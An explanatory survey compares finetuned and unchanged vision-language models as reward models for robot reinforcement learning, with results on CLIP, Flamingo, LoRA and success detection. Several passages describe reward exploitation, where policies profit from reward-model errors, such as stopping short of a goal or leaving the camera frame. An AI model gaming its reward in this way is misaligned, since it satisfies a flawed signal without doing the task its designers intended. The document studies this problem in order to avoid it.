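# Vision-language models as reward models: finetuning for each task versus using them unchanged

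## Rewards from vision-language models, and what finetuning changes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and returns either a similarity score or text. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards behaviour that brought in more reward. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used VLMs as reward models: they give a VLM pictures of the agent at work and a written description of the task, and use its output as the reward. They can either finetune the VLM, which means training it further for this role, or use it as its developers released it.

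### What reinforcement learning needs from a reward

At each time step t the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a reward rₜ follows. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The task does not appear in this expression, so the designer can specify it only through the rewards. If the rewards are wrong, the policy learns to do the wrong thing well. In reward exploitation, a policy earns high reward from the reward model's errors rather than from doing the task.

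A reward can also be correct but useless for training. Suppose a robot gets 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and its starting policy never finishes. Every episode (one attempt, from start to end) then scores 0, so there is no learning signal, meaning a difference in expected reward between better and worse behaviour that is large enough for the policy to improve. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes this the main argument for graded rewards. A success signal at the end doesn't show whether a given action helped, did nothing or undid earlier work.

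A programmer can often write a graded reward in a simulator, because the program holds the position of every object. The MuJoCo humanoid, a simulated body common in this research, comes with a reward for standing up that depends on the height of its centre of mass, but no such reward for kneeling or sitting in the lotus position. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) chose those tasks for that reason in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

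Outside simulation, even the positions are unavailable. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, point out that the real world does not supply the true state, and that the usual substitutes, demonstrations and pictures of the goal, can take a lot of labour to collect. A person can instead watch and score each episode. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained real robots for 6,000 steps per task with at most 70 steps in an episode, so in the runs with human rewards somebody had to score at least 86 episodes. That is manageable for one run on one task, but somebody has to do it again for every new task. A sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" takes almost no effort to write, which is why a reward model that can take the sentence as its input is attractive.

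### Contrastive encoders and generative models

A contrastive encoder has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length, so that images and texts share one space. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it is highest when they point the same way. After training, the encoders can be used to compute this similarity for any image and any text.

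*VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the humanoid work, describes a simple procedure that encodes the task description and the current image of the agent, then gives more reward the better the two match.

This approach is simple, but CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and Radford and colleagues found it weak at counting objects and at estimating the distance to the nearest car. Robot tasks often involve counts and distances. CLIP's similarity scores also have no unit, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the task is done. Zhang and colleagues describe scores from models used in this way as a semantic prior, not a calibrated measure of progress, and note that they often need normalising or thresholding before they work as rewards.

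In a generative VLM, a vision encoder converts the image or video frames into vectors, a connecting module fits these to the input of a language model, and the language model writes a text answer piece by piece. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba, is a common base model, the released VLM on which a reward model is built. Lee and colleagues started from it, as did Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Large Reward Models*. The prompt can contain free text and images, so it can include a scoring rubric, the first frame of the episode for comparison, or two frames to choose between. A short program then converts the answer into a number.

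Rewards can also come from a generative VLM's word probabilities instead of its written answer. *TOPReward* (2026) prompts an unchanged VLM with a question about task completion and uses the probability of the word "true" as the reward, so a yes-or-no question gives a graded score.

The two families overlap. *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023), an earlier survey, includes a third class of hybrids that combine both training objectives. In practice, the more noticeable difference is speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that a direct CLIP comparison takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while methods in which a VLM first writes a caption take about 2 seconds. Generative models are faster when they skip the caption. Wu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model output only a score, which took under half a second.

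### What the model can return

Contrastive encoders return only a similarity score, while generative models can return at least three other kinds of output. The choice among these affects training more than one might expect.

A success detector returns only success or failure. Its typical error is the false positive, where it scores a failed episode or state as a success. A progress score estimates how far the task has got on a graded scale. Wu and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Lee and colleagues use 1 to 5, where 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress that still violates major requirements, and 5 means a final state that meets every requirement.

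Lee and colleagues tested which kind of output trains a policy fastest. For three simulated manipulation tasks, they finetuned the same VLM to predict success, continuous progress or five-step progress, then ran reinforcement learning with each. Both progress scores did nearly as well as the simulator's own reward. The learned success signal did clearly worse, even though the simulator's reward was also a binary success signal. So a binary reward can work well, but it causes problems when it has to be predicted by a model. This is plausibly because one mistake flips the reward from 0 to 1, whereas predicting a 4 instead of a 5 does limited harm. Lee and colleagues found little difference between the two progress scales and chose five steps because human annotators apply them more consistently.

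The last kind of output is a preference, where the model judges which of two frames or clips is closer to the goal. According to Zhang and colleagues, models tend to be more reliable at this than at absolute scores, but a preference is relative and has to be converted into a number before a policy can train on it. Wu and colleagues simply give +1 if the current frame is judged closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it is not. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) finds absolute scores effective where the task has a clear overall notion of progress, and relative ones more robust where states are ambiguous, recur in cycles or stretch over a long task. Its combination of the two also outperformed earlier VLM-based methods. But when Wu and colleagues added their success, progress and preference rewards together, the policy succeeded 55.3% of the time, against 56.6% to 58.9% for the single rewards. These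 gaps are small and each figure comes from one trained policy, so this is only weak evidence that adding rewards together can hurt.

Any of these outputs can refer to a single frame, a stretch of video or a whole episode. Scoring single frames gives the agent feedback while it is still acting, but one frame may not contain enough information to judge progress. If a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first and picking up the second can look almost identical. Scoring the whole episode resolves this ambiguity but delays feedback until the end. Generative and contrastive models can both be used with more than one of these formats. For example, *RoboCLIP* (2023) uses a contrastive model to encode the video of a complete episode, compares it with the encoded task description, and gives the agent the similarity as a single reward at the end.

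### Which weights finetuning changes, and on what data

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Finetuning trains these weights further on new examples. For a reward model, an example might be a video of a robot, the instruction "pull the drawer out", and the correct answer, say 4. Training measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it.

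Full finetuning updates every weight, but many projects update only some. Lee and colleagues froze the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images and trained the rest on 45,072 scored episodes. The model therefore still extracted the same information from each image, but training changed how it turned that information into a score.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, goes further and leaves all the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that most weights in such a network sit in large matrices. Take one of these, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that an input x now produces

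h = W₀x + BAx

Training updates only A and B, which are small because the rank r is small. With d and k at 4,096 and r at 8, the two matrices have 65,536 entries in total, compared with about 16.8 million in the original matrix. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model at first and changes only as it trains on the examples.

For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each finetuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Users can swap these small files between tasks, or add the update BA to the original weights W₀, after which the model runs as fast as before. LoRA matched or beat full finetuning in their tests on language tasks, but judging a robot's progress may require more than LoRA. Wu and colleagues used LoRA alone for their success and preference models, but for the progress model they also trained the vision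 encoder and the module that connects it to the language model.

The examples need labels, and good labels are harder to get than videos. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which teach a model little about what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. Wu and colleagues used no human scores. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labeled each frame with the fraction of the recording that had elapsed, so the frame halfway through counts as 0.5. This scales to any number of videos, but it assumes that progress is steady, so the labels keep rising even when a robot hesitates for ten seconds.

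Wu and colleagues compared their finetuned models with the unmodified Qwen3-VL, using identical prompts. Finetuning reduced the average error of the progress score from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy at detecting success barely changed, going from 69.23% to 69.38%. Some of the improvement in progress scoring may come from learning the labelling convention, since the test labels were also based on elapsed time.

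The term "finetuning" can also be confusing because these papers often use it for the policy. They use it to describe further training, by reinforcement learning, of a robot policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The reward model, finetuned or not, normally stays fixed during this training.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" is more confusing. In computer vision it usually meant recognising categories of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues widened it to whole datasets on which CLIP had not trained, which they used as a proxy for unseen tasks. In both uses, the task is new to the model.

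In work on reward models, "zero-shot" often means that the model's weights are untouched. Rocamonde and colleagues explain it as "learning-free". *TOPReward* uses it for a method with no additional training or finetuning, and the "zero-shot" baselines of Wu and colleagues are Qwen3-VL with its original weights. RoboReward is a finetuned model, but Lee and colleagues write that it was "prompted zero-shot" when they used it to train a robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. They are using the term in its older sense, which is also legitimate, to mean that the settings were absent from the model's training data. But a reader who takes it to mean untouched weights will wrongly count RoboReward's success as evidence for using models without finetuning.

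The same sentence covers their comparison model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robotics data before release. An unchanged model is therefore one that its user has not trained further, even if its developer trained it on robotics data. Here, "unchanged model" means released weights used with only a prompt, and "general reward model" means a VLM trained once on reward labels from many tasks.

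Someone with a task and no reward function has four options. They can finetune a VLM, with or without LoRA, on labelled examples of that task or its environment. LoRA counts as finetuning, though it is small, because the matrices it adds change what the VLM computes. They can use a VLM unchanged and write a description or a prompt. They can apply a general reward model to the new task unchanged. Or they can freeze the VLM and train a small model on its outputs. For example, RL-VLM-F, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues cover, has a frozen VLM pick one image from each pair and trains a separate reward model on those choices. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a lightweight network on encodings from pretrained vision and language models.

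## The case for finetuning the model on the task at hand

Finetuning can teach a VLM distinctions that its pretraining data rarely describes. Few of the internet captions that CLIP trained on mention whether one block rests on another or hovers a centimetre above it. A reward model for block stacking has to make that distinction thousands of times, but usually in a single scene, with one camera and a handful of objects. Because the scene hardly varies and the model doesn't need to judge every task, a modest set of labelled examples from that scene should be enough to teach it to recognise a finished stack there.

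In one small example, Mahmoudieh and colleagues compared the description "yellow object close to a blue object" with a series of images in which the two objects move toward each other. The similarity score from unchanged CLIP rose as the gap closed, then fell at the image where the objects were closest. A policy trained on that score would get the most reward by stopping just short of the goal. Lee and colleagues tested current VLMs in 2026 and concluded that their ability to reward robot tasks still lags far behind what they can do with images and text.

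### Captions made by rule

Mahmoudieh and colleagues dealt with this by finetuning CLIP on captions about spatial relations, and they needed no human labels. They began with images of a simulated robot arm and objects in random positions, with the arm moving at random. CLIP is good at recognising which objects are in a picture, so they used it to locate them. Grad-CAM, a technique that draws a heatmap of the image regions behind a network's output, showed where CLIP responded to a phrase such as "red block", and the hottest point served as the object's position. Geometric rules then turned positions into captions. With x running to the right and y running upwards, object 1 is "on top of" object 2 if

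|x₁ − x₂| < ε₁ and y₂ < y₁ < y₂ + ε₂

The two objects must line up horizontally to within ε₁, and object 1 must be higher than object 2 by less than ε₂. There are nine such rules. "In front of" and "behind" need a second camera at the side, while "close to" and "inside of" need one angled down at 45 degrees.

The Zero-Shot Reward Model is, despite its name, a finetuned version of CLIP. Its training started from CLIP's pretrained image and text encoders and applied CLIP's own objective to new image-text pairs. To compute a reward, the model compares each image with the goal description and with descriptions of other outcomes. The agent receives 1 if the goal description matches the image best and 0 otherwise.

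Mahmoudieh and colleagues then used this reward to train policies on three simulated tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing the yellow block to the right of the red one. On all three, the policies did as well as policies trained on a reward computed from the true object positions. They also matched policies trained with a classifier that had been trained on pictures of the finished task. Unchanged CLIP failed on all three, though it worked for balancing a double pendulum, which doesn't involve relations between separate objects.

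The finetuned reward was also good enough to train 18 policies for stacking and placing blocks of three colours. A single policy then learned to imitate all 18, given a description of each task. It was scored using the blocks' true positions, with one point for each time step in the goal state, in episodes of up to 100 steps. It averaged 29.9 points on the training tasks and 22.4 on 18 tasks with a blue block, a colour absent from its training. A policy that received no description averaged 17.9 and 14.8. The blue-block result is evidence that the policy generalised, but weaker evidence about the reward model.

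These tasks suited the method because simple rules could express their goals. A rule for "the shirt is neatly folded" would be much harder to write than one for "on top of". Mahmoudieh and colleagues also report that training from scratch on the new captions worked well. If so, CLIP's pretraining mattered mainly for making the labels, and most of the remaining benefit came from the purpose-built data.

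### Success as a question about a video

Human labels extend the approach to goals that nobody can write as a rule. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a question about a video, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Human raters watched each recording and marked whether the task succeeded and at which frame, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A program then cut the recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and set the answer to "yes" if the clip ended in a successful state.

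Du and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a generative VLM from DeepMind. They trained its vision encoder and the layers that feed visual information into the language model, and froze the language layers. They expected the pretrained language model to help with instructions that were absent from the finetuning data. They finetuned a separate copy for each of three domains, and in two of them compared it with a detector that engineers had designed for that domain. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

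The simulated household, called the Playroom, contains toys, furniture and several rooms, and its tasks come from instructions that people gave one another. The training set had 546,887 recordings. Before finetuning, Flamingo scored 50%, which is chance level. After finetuning, it scored 83.4% on new recordings from the same source and 85.0% on recordings of new agents doing familiar tasks. The bespoke detector scored 80.6% and 85.4% on the same two tests. Human raters reach about 88% because they disagree with one another.

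New tasks were much harder. In one, the agent had to arrange objects in a square, but the training set had only arcs and triangles. On such tasks, the bespoke detector fell to 49.9% and Flamingo to 59.3%. Flamingo had evidently kept some ability to interpret the words, but a reward that is wrong about four times in ten is a poor basis for training.

The robot domain had six tasks (inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear) and 101,789 human-labelled demonstrations. One finetuned Flamingo covered all six tasks, while the bespoke detector was a smaller image network trained separately for each task. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

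| Test | Detector | Insert small | Insert medium | Insert large | Remove small | Remove medium | Remove large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | Bespoke | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| | Flamingo | 96.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| New camera position | Bespoke | 78.0 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 85.8 | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| | Flamingo | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
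| Extra objects in view | Bespoke | 88.8 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| | Flamingo | 96.1 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Familiar conditions, 100–200 training episodes per task | Bespoke | 68.7 | 70.2 | 89.7 | 86.7 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| | Flamingo | 77.6 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 87.1 |

The bespoke detectors scored highest on every task in familiar conditions. That test set included all the training episodes plus 2,076 new ones, so the scores partly measure how well each detector had memorized its training data. The order changed when Du and colleagues switched to a camera at the back of the basket. The bespoke detectors dropped close to chance on three tasks, while Flamingo lost fewer than 8 points on any task. Adding objects to the basket also barely affected Flamingo, though the bespoke detectors still scored higher on the removal tasks. Flamingo was weaker at removal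 throughout, perhaps because the training data had five times as many insertions as removals.

The last two rows matter most for the claim that a modest set of examples is enough. With 100 to 200 episodes per task, Flamingo came within 2 points of its full-data accuracy on both large-gear tasks and slightly exceeded it on removing the medium gear. Accuracy fell more on the other three tasks, by 9 points for inserting the medium gear, 12 for removing the small gear and 18 for inserting it.

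The third domain was Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people washing dishes, gardening and doing other everyday tasks. Du and colleagues treated the moment when an object starts to change state as the point of success. Unchanged Flamingo scored 50%, and four worked examples in the prompt raised this to 52%. The finetuned model scored 62% on new videos but 99% on its training videos, so it had largely memorised them.

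Du and colleagues used these detectors to train robot policies by filtered behaviour cloning rather than reinforcement learning. The detector picks out the successful demonstrations, and the policy imitates only those. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of 20 attempts per task. In a harder test, where other gears might already be in place, a policy for inserting the large gear succeeded 30% of the time when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the bespoke detector did. Over 100 attempts, that difference is well within chance. Filtering is less demanding of a detector than reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations already exist and the policy cannot search for behaviour that the detector wrongly accepts. Du and colleagues call for a closer study of false positives and false negatives before anyone uses the detectors as rewards.

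Both projects used older base models, CLIP from 2021 and Flamingo from 2022. A current VLM may start well above 50%, as the unmodified Qwen3-VL did in tests by Wu and colleagues, where finetuning barely improved its success detection. They used a different test and different data, but their result means the large gains over unchanged Flamingo may not carry over to newer models.

### Finetuning for one scene or one robot since 2025

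Researchers still finetune VLMs for individual setups, now with much less data. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that test other people's policies day and night. For each task, they steer the robot by hand for less than ten minutes and save about 1,000 images of success and failure. They then finetune PaliGemma, an open VLM, to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?"

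Across five tasks with drawers, a toy eggplant and a cloth, the success rates from these stations correlated with those from human evaluators at 0.942. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 50 attempts and found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes. These figures describe the whole system, including a learned policy that puts the objects back after each attempt. Detecting success is also easier here than it would be for a reward model, because no policy is training on the detector's mistakes.

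*Robometer* (2026) introduces a general reward model for robots and compares its performance before and after finetuning on RoboFAC, another robot dataset. The comparison uses Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's scores rank recordings, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The model reached 0.436 without further training, 0.786 with LoRA and 0.802 with full finetuning. Finetuning also roughly doubled the average gap between its scores for successes and failures. One GPU was enough for the LoRA version.

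In the same experiment, LoRA on the same data reached a τ of only 0.067 when it started from Qwen3-VL instead of the general reward model. Local examples therefore helped a great deal, but only once the model had learned to judge robots from other data. Zhou and colleagues got a usable detector without this intermediate step, probably because a yes-or-no question about one image in one fixed scene is far easier than ranking varied recordings by quality.

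Long tasks need better labels as well as more of them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, worked on folding T-shirts, where labelling frames by elapsed time goes badly wrong. Some attempts at flattening the shirt take much longer than others, so the same flat shirt can get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Their annotators instead marked where each subtask starts and ends. A frame t in subtask k then gets the label

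yₜ = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ · (t − sₖ)/(eₖ − sₖ)

where sₖ and eₖ are the subtask's first and last frames, ᾱₖ is its average share of the total time across all recordings, and Pₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of the earlier subtasks. Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 40%. A shirt that the robot has just flattened then gets 0.5 in every recording, however long the flattening took.

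SARM is a borderline case of finetuning, because Chen and colleagues kept its CLIP encoder frozen and trained new networks on top. Its results still bear on how much task-specific labels can add. They had 200 recordings with detailed labels and 500 with coarser ones, and set aside a tenth of each for testing. They used each reward model to sort 36 real robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right. GVL, a method that prompts an unchanged VLM to estimate progress from shuffled frames, got 11, about what guessing would give. SARM got 20 right when trained on the detailed recordings alone and 32 when trained on the coarser set alone. The coarser set was larger and covered more situations, which apparently mattered more than fine labels.

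Chen and colleagues also used SARM to weight the parts of 200 hours of demonstrations that a policy learned to imitate. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With equal weights, the policy folded the flattened shirt once and never folded the crumpled one. With weights from ReWiND, another reward model trained on the same labelled recordings, it folded the flattened shirt 6 times and the crumpled one 3 times. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the differences from equal weighting are large.

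Finetuning requires someone to annotate each new task, though. *SARM2* (2026) presents a choice between task-specific models, which are accurate but need these annotations, and general VLM reward models, which are too coarse for long, detailed tasks. It instead describes the stages of every task with a shared set of 22 basic actions, so that one model can serve many tasks.

### Learning the look of the demonstrations

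The main objection to finetuning is that a model finetuned on a few examples may learn what those examples look like instead of what the task requires. If the task is to open a drawer, and the drawer is always open when the robot's arm is at the left edge of the picture, the arm's position predicts success as well as the drawer does. Xu, Sun and colleagues called this visual overfitting in *Beyond Pixels* (2026) and tested for it on eight simulated tasks. One of the models they tested was LIV, a vision-language reward model pretrained on kitchen videos, which they finetuned on five successful demonstrations per task.

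The first metric is how consistently the model's scores rise over time in successful attempts, the second is how well the scores rank good, partly successful and random attempts, and the third is the gap in scores between successes and failures. The first two are rank correlations, with 1 as the best value.

| Model and test conditions | Rise with time | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
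|---|---|---|---|
| LIV unchanged, original scene | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| LIV finetuned, original scene | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| LIV finetuned, objects and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIV finetuned, camera turned 30° | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| LIV finetuned, new object colours and sizes | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The objection is partly right. When the scene changed, the gap between success and failure shrank by a third to slightly more than half, which weakens the learning signal. But LIV, finetuned on five demonstrations, still ranked attempts almost as well as in the original scene, even from a new camera angle. It remained far better than the unchanged model, whose ranking scores stayed between −0.08 and 0.07 in the changed scenes.

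Training a policy on such a reward is a harsher test. Xu and colleagues trained a real robot arm to open a box, using rewards from a version of ReWiND trained on a large robot dataset and five demonstrations of the task. In the original scene, the policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts after 40 minutes of training. They then reused the reward model in four altered scenes, with 30 minutes of policy training in each. The policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts when they moved the camera by about 45 degrees, and in none when they moved the box 10 centimetres or replaced it with either of two new boxes. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which a short program computes the reward from tracked points on the objects, and it succeeded 15 to 19 times in each altered scene. Their interest in that method may have affected the comparison, but it is unlikely to fully explain why the policy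 trained with ReWiND never succeeded in three of the scenes.

A model can also fail in the original scene if it was trained only on successes. In a successful demonstration, later frames are always closer to the goal, so a model can fit the data by learning to estimate how late in the video a frame comes. For example, Xu and colleagues trained Video-Language Critic on the same five demonstrations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with time but only 0.01 with the true ranking of attempts, which means it could follow a successful attempt but could not recognise a bad one.

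The remedy is to include failures in the training data. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending covered by its negative examples. A detector that has never seen the wrong object in the basket may well accept it. Some failures are easy to make. Chen and colleagues played parts of their training videos backwards so that progress fell. Without this step, SARM classified 30 of the 36 attempts correctly instead of 35, mostly because it scored bad attempts too highly. Near misses are probably worth collecting on purpose, because a policy will produce them once it is almost good enough.

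There is less agreement on how to handle changes in appearance. Flamingo performed well with a new camera position, but Du and colleagues ran that test on the version trained on the full dataset. They tested the version trained on 100 to 200 episodes only in familiar conditions, so their results don't show that a small dataset gives the same robustness. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the camera and lighting fixed, and they report no tests under other conditions. This is sensible for a permanent robot station, where ten minutes of new images can repair the detector if something moves, but less practical for a robot that has to work in many kitchens.

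## The case for using the model unchanged

A user can leave the VLM's weights alone and change only the prompt. One sentence specifies the task, so nobody has to collect examples from every new scene, label recordings or run a finetuning job. The same sentence works with other VLMs, so the user can switch to a better one as soon as it comes out, whereas a finetuned reward model has to be finetuned again on each new base model. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *D&A* that their prompt-based reward "improves for free" as VLMs advance. They add that finetuning restricts users to open models, which are smaller and less capable than the best closed ones.

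CLIP had already performed other tasks, such as classifying images, without being trained for them, so Lindner and colleagues tried using it unchanged to reward an agent. They also had a safety motive. Alignment researchers had begun to use pretrained models to oversee other models, as in Constitutional AI, where one language model supervises another and people contribute little more than a written list of principles. Lindner and colleagues argue that this approach needs less human feedback than asking people to compare pairs of outputs, and that it may scale better. Most of that work involved only text, and a VLM reward extends it to agents that act on visual input.

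### A reward from one sentence

In its simplest form, the reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encoding of the task description and its encoding of the current picture. If t is the text vector and v(s) is the vector for a picture of state s, then

R(s) = t · v(s) / (‖t‖ ‖v(s)‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖t‖ and ‖v(s)‖ are the vectors' lengths. Rocamonde and colleagues used this formula in place of the simulator's reward and otherwise used standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent acts and stores its pictures. At regular intervals, CLIP encodes a batch of them, a program computes the rewards, and the algorithm updates the policy. The text vector never changes, so CLIP has to encode the sentence only once.

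One weakness is that the score reflects everything in the picture. In a picture of a kneeling robot, the floor, background and lighting all affect the picture's vector, though none of them are in the task description. If they change while the agent moves, the reward changes too.

Rocamonde and colleagues' remedy, goal-baseline regularisation, needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, this baseline is simply "a humanoid robot". Let b, g and s be the vectors for the baseline, the goal and the current picture, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward becomes

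R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L s + (1 − α) s − g‖²

Here proj_L s is the point on the line closest to s, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the regularisation. At α = 0 the projection has no effect, and the reward is the plain cosine again, because s and g both have length 1 and so ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2 s·g. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the picture's position along the line.

Real CLIP vectors have many more entries, but this example uses three-dimensional vectors, b = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). They differ only in the second entry, so that entry separates "a humanoid robot kneeling" from "a humanoid robot". The table gives the reward for two states at three strengths.

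| State | α = 0 (plain cosine) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.949 |

Both states have 0.28 as their second entry, so both project to (0.8, 0.28, 0). That point is 0.32 from the goal, so both states get a reward of 1 − 0.32²/2 = 0.949. Their plain cosines are far apart only because the states differ in the other two entries, which are irrelevant to the difference between goal and baseline.

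This is an improvement if those other entries encode something irrelevant to the task, such as lighting, because the two states then deserve the same reward. But if the second state is an image that barely shows the robot, full regularisation rewards the agent for leaving the frame. Intermediate strengths are a compromise, since the squared distance from the line enters the reward with weight (1 − α)². At α = 0.5, a quarter of it remains, and the gap between the two states shrinks from 0.768 to 0.192.

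Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they treated α as a setting to tune. They used the EPIC distance to compare the reward with human labels for whether the humanoid was kneeling. For a task of this kind, the distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels, so a distance of 0 means perfect agreement. Regularisation lowered the distance for every size of CLIP they tried, with the largest reductions for the small models. Most intermediate values of α worked better than either 0 or 1. Finding the best value requires labelled pictures, which the user wanted to avoid, but the results were not very sensitive to α.

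### What CLIP could teach a humanoid in 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues first tested two classic control problems with known rewards, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. Policies trained with regularised CLIP rewards solved both every time for most values of α, but only after the car environment was given realistic textures.

Their main experiment, run without regularisation, used the MuJoCo humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The success rate was 100% for five poses (kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits), 64% for putting the hands on the hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Further work on the prompts brought no major improvement for the two poses at 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg. They also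 think CLIP could not tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, which looks much the same.

For each task, the researchers trained four policies from different random starts and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. This choice is fair because a user with no other reward could do the same. One researcher then watched 100 episodes and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The researchers acknowledge that a single rater who is also an author may be generous, and they published videos so that readers could check.

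This result was striking in 2023 because earlier projects had either finetuned CLIP, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues did, or reported only limited success with goals described in words. But it depended on the largest public CLIP model and a recoloured scene, and it covered only goals that a single image can show. A reward computed from one frame cannot distinguish walking forwards from walking backwards. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested video encoders for such tasks and saw finetuning for specific environments as a natural next step.

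They also warn that, even with better models, a sentence may leave out something its writer cares about, and that this is more likely for more complex tasks. "A humanoid robot kneeling" leaves out little that matters, but "Tidy the kitchen" leaves out almost everything, including what the robot must not break. For complex tasks, they recommend specifying the reward in several steps, for instance through a dialogue between the user and the VLM, and monitoring the trained agents independently.

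### Success relative to other goals

A cosine similarity has no natural point at which the task counts as done. This didn't matter for the humanoid, which could keep improving its pose, but a task such as opening an app is either finished or not. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, built a success detector from unchanged CLIP by comparing each picture with several goals at once. They computed a probability for the agent's goal l:

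p(l) = exp(cos(s, l)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(s, l′)/τ)

The sum runs over l and a sample of other goals possible in the same environment. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p(l) exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the agent's goal and 0.25 with each of three other goals. At a temperature of 0.01, the agent's goal gets a probability of 0.98, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.1, it gets only 0.35. With a well-chosen temperature, the formula can therefore turn small gaps between CLIP's scores into a clear decision.

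Mahmoudieh and colleagues also compared the goal with other descriptions, but they gave a reward whenever the goal was the best match. A threshold lets the designer require the goal to beat the other descriptions more clearly, which reduces false positives but misses more successes. False positives are especially harmful here because the episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, so the agent is rewarded for unfinished work and loses the chance to finish it. Baumli and colleagues also kept the sample of other goals fixed throughout training. Otherwise the same image could earn a reward at one point in training and none at another.

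The experiments covered two domains. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person, with tasks such as finding an object, lifting it, or placing it next to another one. AndroidEnv is an emulated Android phone on which the agent taps and swipes to open an app from either a set of ten common apps or a larger set with fifty less familiar ones. In each case, a single policy started from random weights, received its goal as text, and trained on CLIP's reward alone.

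The true reward on held-out goals rose with the CLIP reward during training. It stayed lower throughout because CLIP made mistakes, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward exploitation within their training budget. Larger CLIP models, in a range from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were more accurate on recorded Playhouse episodes, and the agents trained on them were more successful.

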